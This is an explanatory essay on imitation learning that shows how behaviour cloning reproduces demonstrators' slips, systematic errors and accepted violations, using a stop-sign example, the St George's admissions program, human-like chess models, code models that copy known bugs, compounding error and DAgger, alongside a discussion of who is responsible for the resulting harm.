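# Demonstrator mistakes in imitation learning and who should answer for them

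## Imitation learning, kinds of mistakes, and senses of responsibility

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by giving it records of someone else acting. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to describe. Nobody can write down every steering correction that a safe left turn requires, and a formula that scores turns tends to have loopholes. Recordings of people turning left avoid both problems. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that demonstrating a behaviour can be easier, more efficient or safer than programming it or letting a robot find it by trial and error.

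The recordings also show people cutting corners, misjudging distances and breaking minor rules, and a machine trained to imitate them may do the same. When such a machine hurts somebody, the people in the recordings, the engineers who trained the machine on them, and whoever put it to work have all contributed to the harm. Which of them should answer for it depends partly on how the training works and partly on what "answering" means.

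### States, actions and policies

A *state* is the situation in which a machine has to choose, as its data describe it. For a car, that includes its speed and position, the signs ahead and the other road users. An *action* is something the machine can do next, such as braking or steering. A *policy* is the rule that gives an action for each state. Today it is usually a neural network, and it often outputs a probability for every available action instead of a single action. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded for a learner to copy.

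The *demonstrator* is whoever or whatever produced the demonstration. Much of the literature says "expert" instead, which presumes competence. The demonstrator can be a person, but Gammelli and colleagues also allow for an existing control program, a store of historical data, or a mixture of several sources. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that the learner normally receives only the action the demonstrator chose. If a driver turns right at a crossroads, for example, the record shows "right" but not whether the driver was certain or nearly went left. Any variation in what the driver would choose becomes visible only across many recordings of the same situation.

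Imitation learning is most literal in robotics, where a human operator steers a robot through a task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the commands. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes Open X-Embodiment, which standardises robot datasets from 21 institutions, and another project that trained a robot model on 20,854 hours of human video labelled with hand movements. Developers of self-driving cars train policies on logs of human driving, so their demonstrators may be ordinary motorists who never set out to teach anything. Developers of language models use imitation learning in *supervised fine-tuning*, where they train a model on example answers written by people or other models. In this case, the state is the text so far, and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

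### Behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, treats imitation as prediction. The designer collects pairs of states and actions and adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to what the demonstrator did. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual training objective in a few steps. Suppose the dataset holds *M* pairs, each with a state *s* and a demonstrated action *a*, and write π(*a* | *s*, θ) for the probability that a network with adjustable parameters θ gives to that action in that state. If the pairs are treated as independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Flipping the sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise, and dividing by *M* makes it an average:

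$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j, \theta)$$

The loss is minus the average log-probability of the demonstrated actions. An action to which the policy gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum being averaged, one at 0.5 adds about 0.69, and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. The loss therefore penalizes a policy most heavily for giving a very low probability to something the demonstrator did. Training repeatedly takes a random batch of the data, computes a small change in θ that would lower the loss, and makes that change. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, designers often use the squared distance between the predicted and demonstrated actions instead.

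This formula does not depend on whether the demonstrated action was a good idea. Santana notes that behaviour cloning assumes the demonstrator acts optimally. Gammelli and colleagues state the assumption slightly more loosely, as "optimal, or at least good, behavior". This assumption lets a designer do without a separate measure of success. When it is false, the loss still goes down as the policy gets better at predicting the demonstrator's mistakes.

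*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to infer the demonstrator's goal. The algorithm looks for a *reward function*, a score for states and actions, that would explain the recorded behaviour, and then plans actions that score well on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe cloning as concerned with how an expert solves a task and inverse reinforcement learning with why. A goal can carry over to conditions where the recorded actions would fit badly, and a machine that pursues the goal well may even outdo the demonstrator. But inferring a goal from behaviour requires an assumption about how reliably people act on their goals. A common choice is to assume a *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrator, who chooses with some randomness but picks better actions exponentially more often than worse ones.

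### A hundred drivers at a stop sign

Suppose a company records 100 cars arriving at a stop sign with no other traffic in sight. Thirty stop completely, and the other 70 slow down and roll through. For simplicity, we can treat this as one state with two possible actions, so a policy is just the probability of rolling. The figures are invented, but rolling stops are common at real intersections when nobody is coming.

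A stop sign is a convenient case because the rule is hard to misunderstand. *Compliance with Legal Regulations*, a field study of Californian drivers, chose it from many "unstigmatic" regulations, roughly those people can break without disgrace. Anyone can observe the behaviour, the sign just reads "Stop", and a white line often marks where to stop. California also gave a summary of its vehicle code to everyone who wanted to take the driving test, so few drivers there could claim not to know the rule.

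The 70 drivers who rolled through may have had different reasons. One meant to stop but let a foot slide off the brake. This driver made a *slip*, a random mistake that varies between drivers and occasions, and would probably stop tomorrow. Some others never saw the sign because a hedge hides it until the last moment. They made a *systematic error*, a mistake or bias that many demonstrators share, or that one demonstrator repeats in the same situations. The rest saw the sign and knew the rule, but rolled through because the road was empty and everybody does it. This is an *accepted violation*, a breach that people commit knowingly because it is customary, like driving a little over the limit on a motorway.

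All of them look alike in the log, which shows a car crossing the line at walking pace. To tell them apart, an investigator has to ask the drivers or look for patterns across many recordings. Slips should be scattered, while errors due to the hedge should cluster at the one crossing that has a hedge. Accepted violations should occur wherever the road is clear and become rarer when a police car is parked on the corner.

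Whether a demonstration is faulty also depends on the standard used to judge it. Santana's examples of imperfect demonstrations are people who overshoot a turn, hesitate, or move jerkily because their controls are too coarse. The standard here is what the demonstrator intended. By that standard, the foot sliding off the brake is a fault but the deliberate rolling stop is not, since the driver did what she meant to do. Under the traffic code, both are faults. Some differences between demonstrators are not faults by any reasonable standard. Gao and colleagues mention operators with different styles, and a cup that one person picks up by the handle and another by the rim.

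The cup example also shows how a learner can add errors of its own. If a policy averages the two ways of picking up the cup, the robot may close its fingers somewhere in between, in a grasp that nobody demonstrated and that does not hold, even though every demonstration was fine. Santana lists other causes of such errors, including a network too limited to represent the demonstrator's choices, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, and delays between a command and the movement. Small errors can also lead to more errors by taking the learner into situations that the demonstrations did not cover, a problem called *compounding error*. A low training loss does not rule out these problems. Gao and colleagues report that policies that predict held-out demonstrations well can still fail at the task. If a car trained only on the 30 drivers who stopped goes straight through a stop sign half covered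 in snow, the drivers' habits are a poor explanation for the error.

### Three parties and four senses of "responsible"

If a company trains a car on all 100 recordings and the car rolls through a stop sign and hits a cyclist, three parties might be responsible. The *data source* is whoever supplied the demonstrations, which here means the drivers and the firm that gathered and published the recordings. In other projects it would include paid operators and annotators. The *designer* selected the data, set the training objective, and tested and released the system. The *deployer* put the car to use, and might be a taxi company or a private owner who supervises from the driver's seat. A company that records its own drivers, trains its own cars and runs its own fleet has all three roles.

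The car itself is not on the list. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) exclude AI systems from moral and legal responsibility on the grounds that no legal system treats them as persons and they cannot choose to act differently. According to the paper, the dominant view in philosophy is that AI systems are not moral agents.

People use the word "responsible" for several different relations, and most later lists of these build on the one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, gives the example of a guest who knocks over an expensive vase at a party. The guest is part of the explanation for the broken vase, but when the host asks who is responsible, she probably also wants to know whom to blame and perhaps whom to charge for it. Tognazzini distinguishes another sense, in which a parent or a professor "has responsibilities",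 meaning duties that come with a role. When an imitating machine causes harm, four senses matter most: having caused the harm, deserving blame for it, owing compensation, and having a duty to prevent a repeat.

Porter and colleagues count a party as having caused a harm if it was *a* cause, even if it was not the only or the most important one. They suggest testing whether the party's contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions that was together sufficient for the outcome. Many people can pass that test for one collision. In practice, people tend to take "cause" to mean more than this. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance advising investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word altogether because of its association with blame.

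Deserving blame means that resentment, reproach or a demand for an apology would be a fitting response. Owing compensation is a legal matter, and a person can owe it without deserving blame, or the reverse. In common-law countries, the usual route to compensation is a negligence claim. An injured cyclist would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury was of a kind the duty was meant to cover. Other rules require less. An employer can owe damages for what an employee did, and strict product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness.

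A duty to prevent a repeat concerns the future and is a kind of role duty. A person can have it without having caused anything. An engineer who joins the car company the week after the collision may have the duty, and a driver in the recordings who has since moved abroad may not. Porter and colleagues propose that such a duty should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable for the person who has it, and compatible with that person's other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously.

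### Control and knowledge

Of the four senses, blame has the most demanding conditions. Philosophers usually name two, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The *control condition* is that the person acted freely enough. Porter and colleagues take this to mean that she was practically able to choose not to be a cause, for example because nobody was applying duress. The *knowledge condition* is that she was aware of what she was doing and of what might follow. The encyclopedia's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes cause from blame with the example of somebody who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If she had no reason to expect an explosion, she still caused it, but her blameworthiness is in doubt.

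Ignorance does not always excuse. In the encyclopedia's main example of the knowledge condition, John presses a wall button, thinking it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. If John had no way of knowing this could happen, he seems not to be blameworthy. If he had ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and excuses him little or not at all. So many writers ask what a person could *reasonably have foreseen*, and not only what she did foresee. They disagree about how specific the foresight has to be. Some hold that John must have thought of a broken arm as a possible result, while others hold that it is enough if he thought somebody might get hurt.

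Porter and colleagues add that a person who meets both conditions deserves blame only if she also fell short of a duty, or of the care that people generally owe one another. They also insist on naming the occurrence for which someone is supposed to be responsible, which makes a large difference in the stop sign case. A driver who knowingly rolled through controlled the pedals and knew the rule, so she meets both conditions for that traffic offence. The collision with the cyclist, perhaps years later and in another city, is a different occurrence, so her control over it and knowledge of it have to be assessed separately.

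## How copying reproduces a demonstrator's mistakes

A behaviour cloner trained on the 100 drivers at the stop sign learns to roll through it about 70 per cent of the time. The training has worked as designed, because the loss is lowest when the cloner's rate of rolling matches the drivers' rate.

### The lowest loss is at the average

Let *q* be the probability of rolling that the policy gives at the stop sign. Each of the 70 rolling drivers adds −ln *q* to the sum, and each of the 30 who stopped adds −ln(1 − *q*). The average loss is therefore

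$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the loss is about 0.61. The loss is 0.69 for a policy that rolls half the time and 3.23 for one that rolls 1 per cent of the time. If a designer trained that second, more careful policy on these recordings, each step would push it towards rolling more often.

The same holds for any number of actions. Write *p*(*a* | *s*) for the share of recordings in state *s* in which the demonstrator took action *a*. The average loss in that state splits into two parts:

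$$-\sum_a p(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s) = -\sum_a p(a \mid s)\ln p(a \mid s) + \sum_a p(a \mid s)\ln\frac{p(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

The first part depends only on how much the demonstrators varied, so no policy can change it. The second part, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the policy's probabilities equal the demonstrators' frequencies. If many people supplied the recordings, those frequencies are an average of their individual habits:

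$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, p_i(a \mid s)$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the habit of demonstrator *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is that person's share of the recordings in the state. If 70 people always roll and 30 never do, the resulting policy is the same as if 100 people each rolled 70 per cent of the time. A courier who appears in the data ten times counts ten times as much as a neighbour who appears once.

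The loss does not depend on whether an action was a mistake, so each slip, systematic error and accepted violation among the 70 adds the same −ln *q*.

The policy learns a separate average for each state that the data distinguish. Suppose a police car stood at the corner during 20 of the 100 recordings, and 4 of those 20 drivers rolled, compared with 66 of the other 80. If the data leave out the police car, the policy rolls 70 per cent of the time whether or not one is there. If better sensors add it to the data, the policy rolls 20 per cent of the time when a police car is there and 82.5 per cent of the time when it isn't, so the company's car would break the law mostly when no police are around.

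The squared-distance loss is lowest at the average action. If the 70 drivers crossed the line at 8 km/h and the other 30 stopped, the best-scoring speed is 5.6 km/h. A car trained this way would roll across the line every time, a little more slowly than the drivers who didn't stop.

Real training only approximates these results, because data are limited and a network uses the same parameters for many states, so demonstrators' habits at one crossing affect its predictions for another. The 70 per cent figure also assumes that the car picks actions in proportion to their probabilities. If the designer makes it always take the most probable action, it rolls every time, but the same setting would remove a mistake that only a minority made.

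### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London built by hand something close to a cloner. The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places and interviewed roughly a quarter of them. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do the first round of sorting. According to Lowry and Macpherson's 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A Blot on the Profession*, he wanted to save the selectors work and also hoped to remove inconsistencies in how they chose. He studied their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results had a 90–95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

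Franglen used no loss function or training algorithm, so his program was a precursor to behaviour cloning rather than an example of it. But he tuned it towards the same target, agreement with past human decisions, so it marked down women and applicants from ethnic minorities, as the panel had. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program introduced no new bias and only reflected what was "already in the system".

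In a 2020 blog post, *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, Joe Collier, one of the two senior lecturers who reported the program, described how it came to light. A senior committee had reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. In 1984 a junior administrator, William Evans, raised concerns, and his line manager told him to keep them confidential. In late 1986 Collier happened to pass Evans's office while Evans was entering applications, and asked him to try one applicant as a white man. The applicant scored 19, low enough for an interview, but scored 37 when entered as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. Race carried much more weight than sex. When Collier confronted Franglen, Franglen told him that it "used to be worse."

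Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's race relations law. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. It could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but decided not to. According to Lowry and Macpherson, a major criticism was that many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias.

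The commission's recommendations followed from this:

- Everyone who takes part in a selection that uses a program has a responsibility to find out what is in it.
- Schools should train selectors to recognise the risk of discrimination.
- No one person should have sole responsibility for any stage.
- The national application form should ask about racial origin, since nobody can compare the success of different groups without knowing who applied.

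The school cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

Comparing St George's with other schools would not have revealed the problem. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European-sounding names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this more worrying than reassuring, because it made them wonder what was happening at other schools.

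### Chess models that blunder like people

Mistakes are easier to identify in chess than in admissions because chess engines play far better than any person. Researchers can use them to grade human moves and a clone's moves on the same scale. Much of this work uses games from Lichess, a free website that rates every player's skill. A *blunder* here usually means a move that lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

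McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine networks called Maia to predict the next move a human chess player would make. Each learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band. The bands ranged from 1100 to 1900 on a site where the average rating is about 1500. Each network was most accurate on players in or near its own band, matching just over half of their moves. Versions of the chess engine Stockfish, weakened to various degrees, matched at most about 41 per cent.

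That peak covers moves of all kinds. The networks matched bad moves less often than good ones, but still predicted blunders better than Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. The researchers also trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder. On a test set in which half the moves were blunders, it was right 67.7 per cent of the time when given only the board, and 71.7 per cent when also given details such as the players' ratings and clocks. Purely random slips would be spread evenly across positions, and a network could not predict them this way. Some blunders are therefore closer to systematic errors, in that many players blunder in certain positions.

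Later models imitate players better. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as an input. It gave more probability than the 1900-level Maia to the moves people actually played, and its lead was larger on blunders and lesser errors than on the best moves. In *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), Maia-3 matched 57.1 per cent of all moves, against 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 on the same test. No model can reach 100 per cent, since even one player does not always choose the same move in the same position.

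The averaging result concerns how often a network blunders, which is easier to match than the exact blunder a player will make. Dziwniel and Lu (2026) come close to testing that result directly in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained two nearly identical networks on 1.8 billion positions and gave only one of them the players' clocks. They sampled moves from each network's probabilities and graded them with Stockfish. In positions where the player had less than 5 per cent of the starting time left, people blundered 11.6 per cent of the time, the network with the clock 11.4 per cent, and the network without it 9.5 per cent. When the researchers gave the network with the clock the same positions but a false reading that showed plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

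The same effect as in the police car example appears here in real data. The network without access to the clock played better than people did when they were in a hurry and slightly worse than they did when they had plenty of time, as one would expect of a single policy averaged over both situations.

A clone can blunder even when something in it represents the better move. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found this in the chess model Maia-2, as reported in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which the model blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. They then trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96 per cent accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating setting. Retraining only the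 network's final layer raised the share of best moves in the lowest rating group from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

The researchers chose positions that the model could solve at a high skill setting, so the jump would be smaller on chess positions in general. Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and a network trained only on beginners' games might have less to recover. Still, in these positions the network had the information needed for a better move, and it blundered because its training had rewarded it for predicting a weak player's moves.

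### Code models and known bugs

Programmers who publish their code are demonstrators for the language models that train on it. A bug that somebody later fixed makes a convenient test of whether a model copies programmers' mistakes. A researcher gives the model the code before the faulty line and checks whether it writes the old bug, the fix, or something else.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (2023), Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues tested code models on 16,899 one-statement bugs from Java projects. The largest version of Codex, an early OpenAI code model, reproduced the bug in 4,452 cases (26 per cent) and the fix in 2,267 (13 per cent). Most of the remaining completions were wrong in some other way.

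In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a well-known collection of real Java bugs. They compared the first line each model wrote with the buggy and corrected versions of the code. They also had each model complete ordinary lines of similar structure, mostly from the same files.

| Model | Exact old bug | Exact fix | Exact match on ordinary lines |
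|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.8% | 27.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7% | 22.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 29.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 7.7% | 10.4% | 26.0% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| CodeGEN-350M | 4.8% | 5.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.3% | 6.2% | 18.5% |

The models that reproduced the most fixes also reproduced the most bugs. GPT-4o wrote either the buggy or the fixed version, character for character, in 55.5 per cent of cases, well above its rate on ordinary lines, and its output was split almost evenly between the two. It had probably seen both versions of this collection in training.

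When a model's training data are secret, it is hard to establish whether they included a particular bug. For *Model See, Model Do*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) therefore used models trained on The Stack v2, a public collection of code, and searched it for 16,899 bugs and their fixes. They found neither the bug nor the fix for 67 per cent of the pairs, both for 13 per cent, only the fix for 14 per cent and only the bug for 7 per cent. Each model then completed every case five times. In all four groups, the models reproduced bugs substantially more often than fixes. This bias was strongest when only the bug was in the training data, and having only the fix there did little to reduce it.

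Exposure clearly matters, but the number of copies in the training data does not explain the whole pattern. Fixes were more common than bugs in that data, and the models favoured bugs even where the search found neither version. One likely reason is that a model generalises from all the code that resembles the passage it is completing. A bug that a competent programmer wrote and reviewers let through probably looks much like ordinary code. Jesse and colleagues found that Codex gave about the same probability to its completions whether they matched a bug or a fix, so those probabilities would not help a user spot the bugs. The bugs it reproduced had also been hard for people to notice. They had survived a median of 265 rounds of changes to the code, compared with 106 for bugs for which Codex wrote the fix.

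These rates don't estimate how often today's coding systems make mistakes. Every test case is a place where a programmer is known to have gone wrong, which biases the test against any system that writes like a programmer. The models in the table are also long out of date, and none of them could run the code and correct it. Those that Al-Kaswan and colleagues used are also small.

### Agreement with the demonstrator as a test

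A clone is usually tested against more behaviour from the same kind of demonstrator, so copying the demonstrators' shared faults improves its score in testing as well as in training. If the policies were tested on another 100 similar drivers, the one that rolls 70 per cent of the time would again score best, and the one that almost always stops would score about five times worse. At St George's, a version of the program that ignored race and sex would have produced different results from the panel's for the applicants the panel had treated unfairly. Its correlation with the panel would presumably have been lower, which would have given Franglen a reason to keep adjusting it.

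A model can score highly and still have faults that affect a small share of cases, such as 60 of 2,000 applicants (3 per cent). Most chess moves are not blunders, so a match rate for all moves is weak evidence of how a model behaves when its demonstrators make mistakes.

People needed a standard that did not come from the demonstrators to find the faults. They used a chess engine, a later correction to the code, or the law on discrimination. Collier tested the program by running it twice, changing only the applicant's sex and race. Dziwniel and Lu used the same method, changing the clock but not the board. The method works only if someone suspects which detail to change. That would have been hard for the committee that approved the St George's program, because the program's decisions looked so much like the ones the school had always made.

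## How small errors grow as the learner acts

How hard a self-driving car brakes now determines its speed and position a tenth of a second later, when it has to act again. By contrast, the admissions program at St George's handled each applicant separately, so a wrong decision about one had no effect on the next form it received.

Suppose the car trained on the 100 drivers chooses an action ten times a second as it approaches the stop sign, and at one step it brakes too gently. It is now going faster than any of the drivers ever was at that distance from the line. The recordings contain no example of what to do there, so the network's output depends on how it extrapolates from other states, and a second mistake is more likely than the first was. The second mistake takes the car even further from the recordings, which makes a third more likely still. Errors can compound this way even if the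 policy is very accurate in the states the drivers visited.

### The cost of one mistake in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how much harm this process can cause. Let *T* be the number of steps in a run. Let *e* be the chance, averaged over those steps, that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visits. A designer can estimate *e* by testing the policy on recordings held back from training. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost of a run. For simplicity, assume the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state.

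Until its first mistake, the learner does just what the demonstrator would have done, so it meets only states that the demonstrator visits. The chance that it makes a first mistake somewhere in the run is at most the sum of the *T* separate chances, which is *Te*. After that, the test on held-out recordings gives no information about its behaviour, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most *T* of those. Therefore

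$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{demonstrator}) + Te \times T = J(\text{demonstrator}) + T^2 e$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the learner goes wrong in at most one run in ten, and each of those runs adds at most 100 to the loss, so the average extra loss is at most 10 per run. To reach that ceiling, the learner would have to make all its mistakes at the first step, with a 10 per cent chance of error there and none later. If the risk is 0.001 at every step, many first mistakes come late, when fewer steps remain. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) sketch this version in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is *e*(1 − *e*)<sup>*t*−1</sup>, and a learner that never recovers adds *T* − *t* + 1 to the loss. Multiplying the two and summing over all steps gives about 4.9 for the same numbers. For a run of 200 steps, the ceiling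 is 40 and the sum is about 19, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss in both versions.

The bound limits only how far the learner's cost can exceed the demonstrator's. If the drivers roll through the stop sign, *J*(demonstrator) already includes the resulting harm, so a car that copied them perfectly would have no extra cost.

### Correcting the learner in the states it reaches

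One remedy is to collect training data in the states that the learner gets itself into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed the best-known method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
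3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy, and go back to step 2.

If the car brakes too late in one round, the data for the next round include the action an expert would take when approaching the line too fast.

The proof of DAgger's advantage compares runs in which the learner acts for some number of steps and the expert then takes over. Giving the learner one more step changes nothing if the expert would have chosen the same action there. If the expert would have chosen differently, the extra step adds at most *u*, the largest loss a single wrong action can cause when the expert acts from then on. It takes *T* such extensions to go from a run that is all expert to one that is all learner, so the total extra loss is at most *uTe*, where *e* is now the learner's error rate in the states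 it reaches itself.

If the expert can correct a mistake immediately, *u* is about 1 and the extra cost in the example is at most 0.1 instead of 10. If recovering takes five bad steps, *u* is about 5 and the extra cost is at most about 0.5. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, *u* is 100 and the limit is 10 again.

The comparison of 10 with 0.1 slightly favors DAgger because it uses the same *e* for both. A policy that must be right in off-course states as well as ordinary ones has more to learn, and may not reach an error rate of 0.001. The formal guarantee also requires the number of rounds to grow with *uT* and the loss to be strongly convex, a condition that simple linear models can satisfy but neural networks generally do not.

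Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a human expert steered a kart round a track floating in space. With plain behaviour cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps they added to the training data, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never after 15. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. DAgger's policies learned to get free because they had been stuck in earlier rounds and the expert had shown them what to do.

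DAgger helps less when earlier outputs have less effect on later ones. It raised accuracy from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent for a program that reads handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess at the previous letter as a clue.

DAgger requires the learner to make mistakes and an expert to correct them throughout training. Letting the learner make mistakes is acceptable in a racing game but not on a public road.

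### When the length of the task matters

Later theorists have found cases where the growth in errors is unavoidable, others where it disappears, and others where it is far worse than quadratic. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions.

Rajaraman and colleagues asked whether quadratic growth was a weakness of behaviour cloning or of imitation in general. They studied tasks with a finite number of states, *S*, where the learner has *N* demonstrations. In the worst case, a learner that clones a deterministic demonstrator performs worse than the demonstrator by an amount proportional to *ST*²/*N*, where *T* is the length of the task, and no method that uses only the recordings does better. A task twice as long therefore needs four times as many demonstrations to keep the gap the same.

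They also proved that consulting the expert during training doesn't improve this worst case. In a state that nobody has visited, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, and they constructed tasks in which a wrong guess keeps hurting its performance. There, *u* is close to *T*, so the DAgger bound is no better than the original one. DAgger helps when the learner can recover from mistakes. It also helps to know in advance where every action leads. Rajaraman and colleagues reduced the growth from *T*² to at most *T*<sup>1.5</sup> for learners with that knowledge and a deterministic demonstrator.

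Foster and others (2024) reached a more optimistic result. As Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) summarise it in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a longer task may do no harm if the designer trains with the log-probability loss described earlier. This can happen because longer recordings also contain more data. If one rule governs the demonstrator's actions at every step, 1,000 recordings of 200 steps give twice as many examples of that rule as 1,000 recordings of 100 steps. The error rate per step can then halve as the length doubles, which leaves *Te*, the chance of going wrong somewhere in a run, unchanged. If the worst possible cost of a whole run is also fixed, so that a crash counts the same on a long drive as on a short one, the length no longer matters.

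Rajaraman and colleagues let losses accumulate at every step and allow the demonstrator's rule to change from one step to the next. In their setting, a longer task increases both the loss a mistake can cause and the amount the learner must learn, and each contributes one factor of *T*.

The optimistic argument depends on the assumption that the learner's network can represent the demonstrator's policy. Often it can't, for instance when a driver reacts to a sound but the car has no microphone. The learner may then be unable to stay on the demonstrator's path, however much data the designer collects. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) identifies a condition on the available policies under which efficient algorithms can still avoid quadratic growth in this case.

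### Continuous actions

The results so far depend on the learner matching the demonstrator's action exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for chess moves or words, but a steering angle is always off by some small amount, so *e* is 1 and the bound *T*²*e* is useless. The outcome depends instead on whether small deviations shrink or grow. Suppose a car is 1 millimetre off its line. After 100 steps, the gap has practically vanished if every step multiplies it by 0.9, but is nearly 14 metres if every step multiplies it by 1.1.

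Simchowitz and colleagues proved that a learner's deviations can grow exponentially even in a system where deviations die out both when nobody touches the controls and when the demonstrator is in control. The proof uses two versions of a machine, each with its own demonstrator. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which version it has, and the corrections that steady one version destabilise the other. Leaving the controls alone would be safe in both versions but would imitate neither demonstrator well.

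The theorem applies if the learner has only the demonstrator's recordings, does not know the machine's dynamics, and uses a smooth policy that depends only on the current state (random noise is allowed if its distribution is the same in every state). It also covers inverse reinforcement learning, unless the algorithm can try actions itself. If the machine is unstable when left alone, no method that uses only recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. However, plain cloning works well if the demonstrator keeps the machine stable and the recordings are varied enough to cover the states near the usual path.

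Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their hard examples. Sending random commands, or none at all, produced larger errors at first than any trained policy did. But those errors did not accumulate, and both approaches eventually did better than all the trained policies.

### Action chunks, injected noise and useful slips

Robot designers had already found ways round the problem by experiment. In *action chunking*, the policy predicts a short sequence of actions and the robot carries out several of them before checking its cameras again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why acting with less information can help. In a machine whose deviations fade by themselves, the danger is that the policy keeps reacting badly to its own small errors. Chunking gives those errors time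 to fade before the policy reacts again.

They prove that, under this assumption and if the policy changes only gradually from one state to the next, the error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the run. Fairly short chunks are enough for this bound to hold. Many robot arms come close to meeting the assumption, because the policy only sends target positions and a fast low-level controller pulls the arm towards them. The proof doesn't cover a machine that falls over unless something keeps balancing it.

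For machines like that, Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the demonstrations. If all 100 drivers stay in the middle of the lane, their recordings don't show how to get back there. If one driver drifts towards the kerb and steers back, the recording contains both a slip and the recovery that a cloned policy lacks. An ordinary cloner learns both, so it acquires a small chance of drifting when the car is centred and a strong tendency to steer back when it is near the kerb. Designers can keep the recovery and give the slip less weight in training if they can tell where the slip ends and the recovery begins.

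*Noise injection* shows the learner how to recover from errors without teaching it to make them. While the demonstrator operates the machine, a computer adds a small random disturbance to each command before the machine carries it out, and the demonstrator must repeatedly correct the results. The log stores the demonstrator's original commands, not the disturbed ones, so the learner sees off-course states paired with the right responses.

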